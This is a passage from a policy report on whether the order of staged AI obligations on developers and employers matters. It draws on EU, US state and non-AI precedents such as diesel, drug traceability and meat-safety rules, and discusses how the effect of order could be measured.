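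The poor quality of New York City's bias audits suggests that the concern about audit capacity was justified. But a delay builds capacity only if auditors believe the requirement will take effect and someone writes standards and secures access in the meantime. California never tested whether a delay would work, because legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill passed.

### Has evidence from an early stage changed a later rule?

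The closest example is the EU's duty on AI literacy, which the 2026 amendment softened. The Council of the European Union said in a draft of the amendment's preamble that experience shared by stakeholders had shown that a uniform duty did not suit all firms and was therefore ineffective. It also cited data showing an extra burden, especially for smaller companies.

Legislators used experience of this duty to change it, but what they learned was mostly about cost. The draft's reasoning relies on what stakeholders reported, not on measurements of whether staff understood AI better or made fewer mistakes. Legislators also revised the same duty rather than using its results to improve the next one.

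The amendment's preamble refers more broadly to "experience gathered" from the parts of the Act already in force, as quoted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The French text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), states that compliance proved more burdensome than expected and that consultations showed a need for further measures to ease it. These are useful lessons about administration, but they do not show which early duties prevented harm.

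Evidence of harm probably helped produce the ban on nudification tools. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, after the Grok images caused an international outcry, and Parliament proposed a similar ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban applied within a year of the outcry. But the evidence came from the public scandal, not from reports that an earlier stage of the AI Act required, and legislators could act quickly because they were already amending the Act for other reasons.

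After the state comptroller reviewed New York City's hiring law, the city accepted most of the review's recommendations on enforcement. This is clearer evidence of learning from an AI duty in operation, although it changed how officials enforce the law rather than what the law requires. None of these examples shows a duty on model developers producing information that improved a later duty on deployers.

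### Regulatory stages and new models

Advances in AI capabilities "can be measured in months", according to *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative AI. In the EU, hiring duties take effect 28 months after model duties, and a developer that replaces its main model every six months would do so four times in that period. The EU's Code may go two years between reviews, and California's summaries will be a year apart.

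Both economic models leave this problem out. In them, AI is a single technology that either is or is not harmful, so evidence accumulates until society can be fairly sure which. In practice, a new AI model can reopen the question. Acemoglu and Lensman do partly account for the relative pace of learning and progress. If regulators use a tax to slow dangerous uses, the best tax in their model eventually falls to zero only if society learns about the risk faster than the technology improves.

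Shorter stages would help, but legislators can seldom rewrite a law every six months. They can instead collect information that stays useful when models change. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour duties on companies partly because the companies at the frontier change less quickly than their models. An employer that uses AI in hiring, for example, could record monthly rejection rates. If those rates changed suddenly after the developer updated its model, the employer would have a reason to investigate, even without knowing how the new model worked.

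## Do early obligations make later ones more or less likely to survive?

Lessons from an early duty are useful only if the later duty takes effect. In the EU, Colorado and California, legislators postponed, replaced or dropped planned AI duties before firms had to meet them. Political scientists make two opposing predictions about how a first duty affects later ones. It may create firms, officials and voters who want more duties, or it may create groups that benefit from the first duty and prefer to stop there.

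### Steps that build support

The prediction that early obligations help later ones survive comes mainly from climate policy. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, by Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, describes how California and the EU supported clean technology first and put a price on carbon later. The early support made the technology cheaper and built up industries with a financial interest in further emissions cuts. The paper also warns of lock-in and of firms capturing too much public money.

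For example, Germany began guaranteeing fixed prices for renewable electricity in 2000, according to *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017). The large utilities were reluctant, so the law directed the benefits to new manufacturers and investors, who then defended it. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, and later set a target of at least 80% for 2050.

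Germany also reduced opposition by exempting energy-intensive companies from some of the cost. By 2016, more than 2,100 companies, which together used about a quarter of the country's power, had at least a partial exemption. Such exemptions can be temporary. Power companies at first received free permits under the EU's emissions trading system, but later had to buy them at auction.

*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found the same order, leading towards carbon pricing, consistently across the G20 and 18 other large emitters. A pattern in timing doesn't prove that the early policies caused the later ones, and Pahle and colleagues admit that causation is very hard to establish.

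The United States tried the same strategy with less success. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean-energy factories, partly in the hope that people who gained from them would defend the law. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, 85% of the investment was slated for Republican-controlled districts. A Republican-controlled Congress still cut back much of the law in 2025.

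The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?* compares voters in counties that received such factories with voters in similar counties that did not, and finds no increase in support for the Democratic presidential candidate in 2024. Local people interviewed around two battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky, valued the jobs but mostly credited their state governments. People who disliked the projects already lived in the area, while those who expected to work at the plants often had not moved there yet. In Marshall, Michigan, three critics of the local plant won seats on the township board.

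AI obligations offer potential supporters little, because they impose costs on firms and give most people a protection they may never notice. A rejected job applicant who received a fair review is unlikely to campaign for bias testing. The clearest beneficiaries are auditors, compliance lawyers and the officials who supervise the rules. The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act gave the AI Office new powers but delayed the obligations for AI used in hiring by 16 months. Early obligations can therefore strengthen the body that supervises them without protecting later ones.

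### Winners who stop halfway

Dewatripont and Roland advise starting with reforms that create support for the next ones, which assumes that the early winners will want reform to continue. Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) argues that in the former planned economies they often did not.

Economists had expected the main threat to reform to come from its losers, such as unemployed workers and pensioners, who would vote the reformers out before the benefits arrived. Voters did remove reform governments in six of the countries that had reformed most, but only two of those countries' scores on a World Bank index of market reform fell by the end of 1994, and only slightly. Merlevede and Schoors counted more reversals, using a different index and more years. Countries that often changed governments also tended to reform further than those with secure rulers.

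Hellman found that the obstacles to further reform came instead from people who had gained from the first reforms. Managers of state firms could buy oil and gas at subsidised prices and sell them abroad at world prices. They had supported free trade, but free domestic prices would have ended their profits. In Hellman's model, such winners support reform until their gains peak, then veto further reform. They are few and each has a lot to lose, so they organise more easily than the many people who bear the cost.

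The model predicts that partial reform should produce both the most concentrated gains and the highest costs to society. Hellman grouped the countries by how far they had reformed:

| Group | Economic output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow reformers | 72% | 30% |

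The last column gives the increase in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, between 1987–88 and 1993–94. The two middle groups did worst on both measures, and their progress was the most uneven across kinds of reform. Hellman does not claim that this proves causation. Countries that stopped halfway may have had weaker institutions from the start.

The EU's legacy exemption could create winners of this kind. A software firm with an exempt hiring tool would have lower costs than competitors that launch new tools after December 2027, so it would have a reason to oppose ending the exemption. But that advantage does not exist yet, so it is too early to know whether firms will lobby to keep it.

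### When regulated firms turn on their rivals

Regulated firms may also come to support further regulation out of self-interest. Levmore (2010), in *Interest Groups and the Problem with Incrementalism*, gives the example of a city that requires wheelchair ramps in new buildings and later considers requiring them in older commercial buildings. If the city had proposed ramps everywhere at once, all the owners might have united to defeat the proposal. Once the owners of new buildings have paid for their ramps, they have little reason to help the other owners oppose the second requirement, and may prefer that their competitors pay too.

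In Massachusetts, the trade group for restaurant and bar owners also stopped opposing a statewide smoking ban after 70 municipalities had banned smoking in restaurants and bars, according to Reason's *Divide and Conquer*. Many of the group's members already had to comply with local bans.

Levmore worries that a later step can pass even if it does more harm than good. The problem is worst when firms cannot recover what they spent on the first step. It is smaller when legislators learn from experience, though Levmore doubts they learn much. As a possible remedy, legislators could disclose their final aim at the start and promise not to regulate beyond it for a time.

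The EU published the AI Act's full timetable of staggered obligations in 2024. This was fair to firms, but it gave those with later duties two years' notice and a common deadline to oppose. Staggering obligations is a better way to divide opposition when firms don't know that they will be regulated next.

There is a more basic reason why Levmore's mechanism may not help an upstream-first law. It works between competitors. A model developer with duties has a reason to want the same duties for other developers, but employers and hiring-tool firms are its customers. If their duties are expensive, they may buy less AI. The developer therefore has little reason to defend the next stage and may want to stop it. (In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer does gain from a strict duty on its customers, but only because buyers there pay more for a safer product.)

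Regulating downstream companies first might create more useful allies, because employers and vendors that depend on their suppliers' information have a reason to ask legislators to regulate those suppliers. This is only an inference from their incentives, and New York is not a test of it because its downstream and upstream laws are unrelated.

### EU sustainability reporting

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects, also started with the largest firms. Sidley's *EU Omnibus Package* (2025) describes three waves. The first covered listed companies and other "public-interest" firms, such as banks, with more than 500 employees. Their first reports were due in 2025. Other large companies were due to report in 2026, and smaller listed companies in 2027.

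In April 2025, when wave one's first reports were already due, the EU adopted the "Stop-the-Clock" law. It moved wave two's first reports to 2028 and wave three's to 2029, according to Eye on ESG's *EU Delays CSRD and CSDDD Implementation with Stop the Clock Directive* (2025). Wave one got no delay, but the European Commission later let its companies leave out some information for two more years, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts “quick fix” for companies already conducting corporate sustainability reporting*.

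The EU then cut the scope with a directive of February 2026, under which only companies with more than 1,000 employees and yearly turnover above €450 million have to report, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026). This exempts about 85% of the companies previously covered and leaves around 6,500, according to XBRL International's *CSRD revisions and digital reporting update from the European Commission*. By those figures, the original law covered about 43,000.

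Unlike the delay, the new limits depend on company size rather than wave, so they also removed part of wave one. Companies with 500 to 1,000 employees drop out from 2027 (Accountancy Europe, 2026), and governments may exempt them for 2025 and 2026 as well. A listed company with 700 employees that has already published a report can therefore stop, while an unlisted company that has never published one will have to start if it has 3,000 employees and enough turnover.

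Under the directive, companies with fewer than 1,000 employees also no longer have to give larger business partners more information than a voluntary standard contains. Large companies had been able to pass part of their reporting work down to suppliers, so the first stage probably created opponents among firms that had no reporting duty of their own.

### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Under section 404, a listed company's managers must assess its internal controls over financial reporting (the checks meant to catch errors and fraud in its accounts), and an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls.

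The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, first required compliance from companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million, for financial years ending from November 2004. Smaller companies were due to follow in 2005, but the SEC repeatedly postponed their start. Their managers' assessments began with financial years ending from December 2007. By then the auditor's opinion had a separate, later date, which the SEC eventually postponed to June 2010.

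The requirement for an auditor's opinion never took effect for the smaller companies. Congress permanently exempted them in July 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, which otherwise made financial regulation much stricter. In 2011 the SEC's staff recommended keeping the requirement for companies just above the size limit for that exemption. But in 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with yearly revenue below $100 million, including some that had been complying since 2004.

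Section 404 is a useful comparison because it imposed the same duty on large and small companies. Complying cost small companies more relative to their income, because even a simple audit of controls takes a minimum amount of work. For small companies, Congress kept the managers' own assessment, which was cheaper, and dropped the requirement to pay an outside auditor.

### Federal bills that would override state AI laws

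In the United States, state AI duties may not last even after they take effect, because Congress can override state laws. In May 2025, the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

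Members of Congress have since proposed combining pre-emption with federal duties. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

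A Senate draft from September would go further. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The House draft would mainly threaten the duties that frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place on AI developers. New York City's audit law and California's rules on automated decisions govern the use of AI, so they might survive. Taking effect early would not protect California's SB 53, though federal duties might replace much of what it requires.

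Developers have taken different positions on state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from the growing number of state laws. That August, it urged California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year ban on state laws was too blunt. He wanted a national transparency standard, which could then replace state laws. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

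OpenAI and Anthropic both showed interest in a single set of rules for developers. This partly fits Levmore's argument, because a national standard would bind their rivals too. It would also let developers reuse their earlier compliance work. But none of these positions includes stronger duties on employers or hiring-tool firms.

### Did the order cause the retreat?

The table lists five cases in which legislators or regulators cut planned duties. If the order of the stages were the main cause of these cuts, most of them should have come after an earlier stage took effect.

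| Law | Had an earlier stage started? | What shrank | Who gained from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for model developers | High-risk duties, delayed by 12 to 16 months | Hiring-tool firms, employers and others |
| Colorado's 2024 act | No | Reasonable care, impact assessments and other preventive duties | Hiring-tool firms, employers and others |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yearly outside audits from 2030, dropped before the bill passed | Large model developers |
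| EU sustainability reporting | Yes, for wave one | About 85% of the companies covered | Mostly smaller companies |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | Yes, for larger companies | The auditor's opinion | Smaller companies |

Colorado is the strongest evidence against blaming the removal of AI obligations on the order in which they start. Legislators removed most of the state's original act, even though it set a single start date for employers and companies that supply hiring tools, and no earlier stage had created beneficiaries or opponents.

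The number of firms affected explains more, because a few large developers are easier to prepare and supervise than thousands of employers. But Pahle and colleagues describe a common expectation in political economy that a few firms facing high costs should organise more easily than many firms facing small ones. By that reasoning, the duties on model developers should have been the first to be dropped. They probably survived partly because they cost little relative to the companies' size and required little that the companies could not already do.

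The cost of compliance could explain all five cases, since legislators tended to keep disclosure and documentation requirements and to cut outside audits, impact assessments and duties on small firms. This also happened upstream, where California dropped audits that would have applied only to large developers. Illinois is an exception because its frontier law requires outside audits. It is also the best example of the hopeful prediction in AI, because it built on the kind of disclosure law that California had passed a year earlier. But Illinois added duties only for developers, not for companies further down the supply chain.

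Missing standards were an obstacle in the EU, but legislators also delayed duties that did not depend on them, such as notices to job applicants. The EU cut sustainability reporting requirements after the first wave of companies had begun using the official standards. In the United States, guidance suited to smaller companies appeared in 2007, but the SEC kept postponing the auditor's opinion requirement for those companies for three more years.

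Lobbying helped shape these cuts, but firms also lobbied against duties that survived. The EU's duties on models still started on time after Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Lobbyists seem to have done best when they could argue that a duty affected many small firms, cost a lot or depended on unfinished rules. They could make all three arguments against duties on deployers.

Legislators scheduled the harder duties later because they were harder, and cut them for much the same reason, so the order was probably not the main cause of the cuts. But the timetable did make the cuts easier. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, no employer had to comply with the hiring duties yet, and no applicant would lose a right already in force. If those duties had started in August 2025, the EU might have had to ease them as it eased reporting for wave one, by exempting smaller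 firms and reducing the requirements for the rest. Larger employers would then probably still have had some duties in 2026.

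## What do staged rules in other industries show?

Staged financial and sustainability rules changed what companies had to report. Other staged rules changed physical products such as fuel, medicines, meat and vehicles, and in some cases regulators or researchers measured the results.

### Cleaner fuel before cleaner trucks

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised strict limits on pollution from new diesel trucks and buses. The limit for particles such as soot fell by 90% from model year 2007. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, fell by slightly more, in steps that ended in 2010. DieselNet, a trade information service, reported that EPA had designed the limits to force truck makers to fit particle filters to their exhausts.

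Diesel at the time could contain 500 parts per million of sulphur, enough to foul those filters, according to Construction Equipment's *Diesels Lunge Toward the Emissions Goal Line*. EPA therefore treated the truck and its fuel as a single system and cut the sulphur limit by 97%, to 15 parts per million, from mid-2006. Fuel terminals were due to switch in July and filling stations in September. Stations were selling the new fuel by mid-October, around the time the first of the new vehicles reached the market.

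If EPA had swapped the dates, truck owners would have paid for filters that their fuel then damaged. Until 2009, EPA let refiners make up to 20% of highway diesel to the old standard. Because that fuel would damage the new filters, suppliers had to keep it separate and only older trucks could use it.

DieselNet reported that the diesel and car industries supported the sulphur limit but warned that the emission limits might not be feasible. They had good reason to want the oil refiners regulated, because they could not meet the emission limits without low-sulphur fuel.

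EPA forecast that the standards would prevent 8,300 deaths and cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 2.6 million tons a year, according to *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017). The measured results are narrower. *School Bus Rebate Program and Student Educational Performance Test Scores* cites studies in which filters and related devices cut particle emissions from school buses by 60% to 90%, and particle levels inside the bus by 50% to 60%. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared EPA's assumptions with outcomes in 2022 and found that new engines had consistently tested below the limits.

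These results are for the technology and the standards. Nobody ran the programme in the opposite order, so the case for putting fuel first comes from engineering. That case is still strong, because sulphur damages a filter regardless of how firms respond to the law.

### Drug makers before pharmacies

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act is meant to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines away from patients by making each package traceable. The manufacturer puts a unique identifier on the package and sends a matching electronic record to the wholesaler, who passes it on to the pharmacy. If the manufacturer sends no record, the pharmacy cannot check the package.

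The act's final duties took effect for the whole chain on 27 November 2023, but firms' systems were not ready to exchange the data. The US Food and Drug Administration first gave firms a year to stabilise their systems. In October 2024 it granted further exemptions, with a different end date for each type of firm. It had already given small pharmacies until 2026 to comply.

| Exemption due to end | Who had to comply from then | What happened |
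|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Manufacturers and repackagers | Ended on schedule |
| 27 August 2025 | Wholesalers | Ended on schedule |
| 27 November 2025 | Pharmacy companies with at least 26 full-time pharmacists or technicians | Trade press described the industry as ready shortly before |
| 27 November 2026 | Smaller pharmacy companies | Too recent to judge |

The FDA wanted to avoid disruptions that could delay patients' medicines. The new dates gave each group time to stabilise its systems after its suppliers had finished theirs, according to RXinsider, a pharmacy trade publication. To qualify for the new dates, a firm needed documents showing that it had at least tried to connect with its immediate trading partners. The act's more basic duties still applied to everyone, according to NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards.

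Healthcare Packaging's *FDA's Phased Exemptions Aim to Smooth Supply Chain Compliance* reported in 2025 that the first two exemptions had ended as planned and that the industry appeared ready for the rest. This is evidence of compliance, but it does not show whether fewer counterfeit drugs reached patients or whether a second common deadline in 2025 would have worked just as well.

The rules affected some pharmacies before those pharmacies had to comply. The wholesaler AmerisourceBergen (2025) told small pharmacies that its new process for returning medicines would apply to them from August 2025, 15 months before their exemption was due to end. A model developer whose duties start early could similarly require its customers to supply information or follow new procedures before the law does.

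FDA's staged deadlines for drug companies are the closest match to the documentation duties in AI laws, because in both cases a later firm needs information from an earlier one. FDA left only three months between one link in the supply chain and the next, about the head start that would help employers in Colorado. The EU's hiring duties come 28 months after its model duties, and the need for documents cannot explain most of that gap.

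### Large meat plants before small ones

In 1996 the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) adopted rules that required meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could occur and control it. It also set a maximum rate of *Salmonella* for each type of product, based on national surveys from before the rules. The rules took effect at about 300 of the largest plants in January 1998. Plants with 10 to 499 employees followed in January 1999, and those with fewer than 10 in January 2000, according to an FSIS press release.

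Inspectors took the samples and sent them to government laboratories. The table shows the share of samples that tested positive in each group's first year under the rules. The data come from FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003*.

| Product | Before the rules | Large plants, 1998 | Small plants, 1999 | Very small plants, 2000 | All plants, 2003 |
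|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 20.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| Pigs | 8.7% | 5.8% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 1.7% |

Most groups were below the old national rate in their first year. Small pig plants were at more than double that rate in 1999, but fell to 7.7% a year later and 3.5% the year after. If their rate was similar in 1998, FSIS had delayed the rules for some of the plants that needed them most. Staging rules by size makes compliance easier for small firms, but their products are not necessarily safer. An AI law that gives small employers longer to comply could also delay the rules for some of those that need them most.

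One comparison comes close to testing the effect of a start date. FSIS took some samples of ground beef from small plants in 1998, before the rules applied to them, and 16.4% were positive. In 1999 the figure was 4.2%. Over the same period the rate at large plants, whose duties had not changed, rose from 4.9% to 6.7%, so the fall at small plants does not look like part of a general improvement in beef.

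The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The 1998 figure for small plants comes from only 171 samples, compared with 15,610 for the 1999 figure. FSIS usually took about 53 samples of ground beef in each round of tests at a plant, so the 171 samples may represent three or four plants. Small plants may also have been grinding meat from animals that large plants had slaughtered. If so, the first stage could have made the second look more effective.

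FSIS warned against reading the figures as trends because it tested different plants each year and weighted the earlier surveys, but not the later tests, by how much each plant produced. The agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman, nevertheless publicly credited the programme with cutting *Salmonella* at small plants by almost 50%, as Maxwell (1999) reports in *HACCP PLAN WORKING AT SMALL PLANTS*.

The figures also measure bacteria rather than illness. People eat meat from plants of every size and rarely know which plant supplied a meal, so national illness figures cannot easily show the effect of each stage.

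Large and small plants mostly did not need each other's records, so FSIS could have chosen another order. But the later stages took effect on time, whereas the planned requirement in US accounting law that smaller companies get an auditor's opinion did not.

### Old products that stay in use

Rules for new products can keep old ones in use longer. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews US laws that set stricter limits for newer cars, power plants and factories. Legislators may write laws this way because building pollution controls into a new plant usually costs less than adding them to an old one, and because it seems unfair to change the rules after a firm has invested. Existing firms may also support strict rules for newcomers because such rules protect existing firms from competition.

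The drawback is that a more expensive new product makes the old one worth keeping. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins model this for trucks. A company buys a new truck only if its future earnings cover the price, and retires an old one when its yearly running costs exceed its yearly revenue. If a rule raises the price of new trucks, companies buy fewer, freight rates rise, and old trucks stay profitable for longer. In the model, each extra dollar on the price raises the revenue a truck must earn each year by

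*r* / (1 − e<sup>−*rT*</sup>)

where *r* is the interest rate and *T* is the truck's life in years.

Suppose the interest rate is 5%, a truck lasts 20 years, and the rule adds $8,000 to its price, which is within the range the industry predicted for 2007. Yearly revenue per truck then has to rise by about $630. If the running costs of an old truck grow by $1,000 each year, its owner will keep it about seven and a half months longer.

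Howard Gruenspecht's 1982 paper, *Differentiated Regulation*, estimated how much this mattered for the emission standards that US cars had to meet from 1981. It combined data on how drivers respond to car prices with an estimate of what the standards cost. According to Stavins's summary, the standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher for the first four years than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15% lower. These figures come from a model rather than air measurements, and the harm they imply was small and temporary.

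Power plants last longer than cars, so the effect can last longer too. Under a US programme called New Source Review, new plants needed the best available pollution controls, but old plants needed them only after a major modification that raised emissions. One study in Stavins's review found that environmental regulation had increased the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. It mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions, but another study concluded that the delay in retiring old plants had harmed the environment. The programme also discouraged owners from improving old plants, because an upgrade could end their exemption. From 1999 the government took several electricity companies to court, alleging that they had passed off major upgrades as routine maintenance.

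Buyers can also act before a rule starts. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins studied monthly sales of heavy trucks in the United States from 1991 to 2015, allowing for oil prices, economic output and the season. They found that buyers bought several thousand extra trucks a month in the months before the 2007 standards, and about that many fewer a month afterward. Lam and Bausell's *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation* (2007) had found a similar rush before the previous standards, when truck production rose by 20% to 23% in six months.

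The consultancy ERM, however, found no evidence of early buying before any of four rounds of standards, a finding that an industry analyst dismissed as nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022). The sales study seems more convincing for 2007 because it separates early buying from other causes of high sales. In any case, the 2025 retrospective analysis found that early buying had a minimal effect on emissions by 2022. EPA's biggest error was assuming that owners would scrap older vehicles faster than they did.

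### The AI Act's exemptions for existing systems

The AI Act's exemption for hiring tools is more generous than the exemptions for cars and trucks. A car maker could not keep building its 1980 model after the 1981 standards took effect, so the number of exempt cars fell as old ones wore out. A software firm can keep selling new copies of an exempt hiring tool, and existing copies do not wear out.

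Rushing to market would also be cheaper for software firms than buying early was for trucking companies, which had to pay for every truck. A single early sale exempts a software firm's whole design. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warns that the incentive to rush is greatest for the riskiest systems because they face the most duties. His warning is a prediction, and a rush that requires only one sale per product may never show up in sales data.

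The EDPB and EDPS objected in 2021 to an exemption for existing systems. In January 2026, they pointed out that delaying the high-risk duties would also let more systems qualify for the exemption.

AI developers replace their products much faster than transport companies do, which should weaken the effect. The average US school bus runs for 16 years. Many AI models leave service within a year or two, and a new model must meet the EU's model duties from its first day on the market. The exemption for older models also ends for everyone in August 2027. The exemption will probably do little lasting harm, except perhaps where people keep using an old open model they have downloaded.

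Fast replacement helps less with hiring tools, because a firm loses the exemption if it significantly changes a tool's design. Like the owner of an old power plant, the firm has a reason to put off improvements. If firms normally redesigned or withdrew a third of the remaining exempt tools each year, about 30% would be left after three years. If the exemption led them to postpone half of those changes, about 58% would be left.

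A model developer could unintentionally end the exemption by retiring the model a hiring tool runs on, because the software firm would then have to switch to another one. But neither the exemption nor the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment says whether a new model counts as a significant change in the tool's design. If it does, most tools that rent their model from a large developer will probably lose the exemption within a few years, and firms that want to keep it may run an old open model on their own computers. Otherwise, a tool could stay exempt through several generations of models, and its behaviour could change each time.

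Stavins adds that legacy exemptions do more damage when technology improves quickly, because the gap between the old product and its replacement is larger. This matters for AI only if newer tools are fairer as well as more capable, and there is little evidence on whether that is true of the tools employers use.

### What AI has in common with these industries

The order of dates mattered most for diesel, where one firm's product would have damaged another's. AI has few dependencies this strict. Poor documentation makes a hiring tool harder to test, but the software firm can still run its own tests on the model, and an employer can still track whom it rejects. But only the developer can change the model's training data, so a rule requiring a software firm to fix faults in that data would have to apply to the developer first. The EU's documentation duties are closer to the drug records, which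 justify a short head start because they help a later firm comply.

Meat inspectors could count *Salmonella* at every plant before and after the rules began, but discrimination is harder to count, as the gaps in New York City's bias audits show. FSIS's figures had problems too, but the agency chose the samples, used its own laboratories, and had national surveys from before the first start date.

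The drug rules rely on a package staying the same from the factory to the pharmacy, but a hiring tool may change from month to month because the model developer, the software firm and the employer can all alter how it works. A record linking a rejected applicant to a tool is therefore of limited use unless it also identifies the version and settings in use at the time.

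## Can the effect of order on AI safety be measured?

Measuring the effect of order directly would require places that introduced the same rules in different orders. No legislatures have done this for AI, and regulators of fuel, medicines and meat did not do it either.

### The ideal comparison

Suppose 20 similar states agree to adopt the same two duties, one on model developers and one on employers, two years apart. They draw lots to decide which duty each state adopts first. In every state, one agency counts wrongful rejections the same way, from two years before the first duty until several years after the second. The table shows one possible result, with invented numbers.

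| Wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants | No duties | One duty | Both duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers first | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Employers first | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Here order matters only in the interim period. If the two rows still differed after both duties applied, order would have a lasting effect.

Assigning the order by lot matters because states with strong regulators might otherwise all choose the same order. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that if places adopt a policy on random dates, the standard difference-in-differences method gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the policy's effects.

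Researchers could estimate the interim difference without seeing both orders. If they find that the developers' duty alone prevents 10 wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants under one law, and that the employers' duty alone prevents 20 under another, the difference is 10 per 1,000. They could not estimate a lasting effect this way, because they would need data from places that have been through both stages.

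### Comparing early and late adopters

Legislatures do not adopt laws at random, so researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in an outcome in a place that adopts a law with the change over the same period in a place that does not. It assumes that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both places without the law.

The method can give wrong results when places adopt a law at different times. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows one duty that prevents 10 wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants in its first year and 30 in its second.

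| State | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (duty starts in year 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Late (duty starts in year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Never | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Between years 2 and 3, the late state's figure falls by 10 while the third state's stays the same, so comparing them gives the correct effect, a fall of 10. But comparing the late state with the early one, whose figure falls by 20, would wrongly suggest that the duty caused 10 extra rejections.

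The standard regression for such data mixes both kinds of comparison. According to *Difference-in-Differences Methodology* (2019), the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression uses places already under a law as controls, and so subtracts part of the law's growing effect. For the nine numbers above, the regression estimate is a reduction of 10, while the true average over the three state-years with the duty is about 17.

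In *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), Callaway and Sant'Anna propose estimating a law's effect separately for each group of adopters in each period. Researchers can then compare new adopters only with places that have not adopted the law yet or never will.

A study of order needs even more places, because each one adopts two duties. To find out what the employers' duty adds to the developers' duty, researchers need places that have adopted only the developers' duty so far.

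### Why AI is a hard case

Large developers sell the same models almost everywhere. If the EU's duties led OpenAI to test its models more carefully, employers in Texas would benefit too, and a comparison of Europe with Texas would find no effect. Employers' duties mostly change what happens in one place, so their effects are easier to see. Studies may therefore make downstream duties look more useful than upstream ones even if both work equally well.

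Studies of staggered laws also often assume that nobody reacts before the start date, as *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) explains. Truck buyers reacted before the 2007 emission standards took effect, and AI firms probably will react early too. If employers start checking their tools in mid-2027, the "before" figures from that autumn will already include some of the benefit of the EU's hiring duties. If software firms rush poor tools to market instead, those figures will look unusually bad.

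The first duties to take effect in California and New York City also address different harms, so a difference in outcomes between the two would provide little evidence about the effect of order.

There are also too few regimes to compare. Suppose researchers found six comparable regimes, three for each order, and the three upstream-first regimes all had less harm than the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three regimes out of six, so chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

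AI itself changes during every interim period. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this problem in a plan for evaluating India's data protection law, whose main provisions start while Indian firms are adopting generative AI. It proposes comparing Indian firms with firms that have the technology but are not covered by the law. This works less well for duties on model developers, because a firm outside the law that uses the same model also benefits from any improvement the law has caused.

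### Two natural experiments with AI laws

No published study appears to have compared the same AI duties taking effect in different orders. But researchers have used individual AI laws as natural experiments, in which a real event divides people or places into groups roughly as an experiment would.

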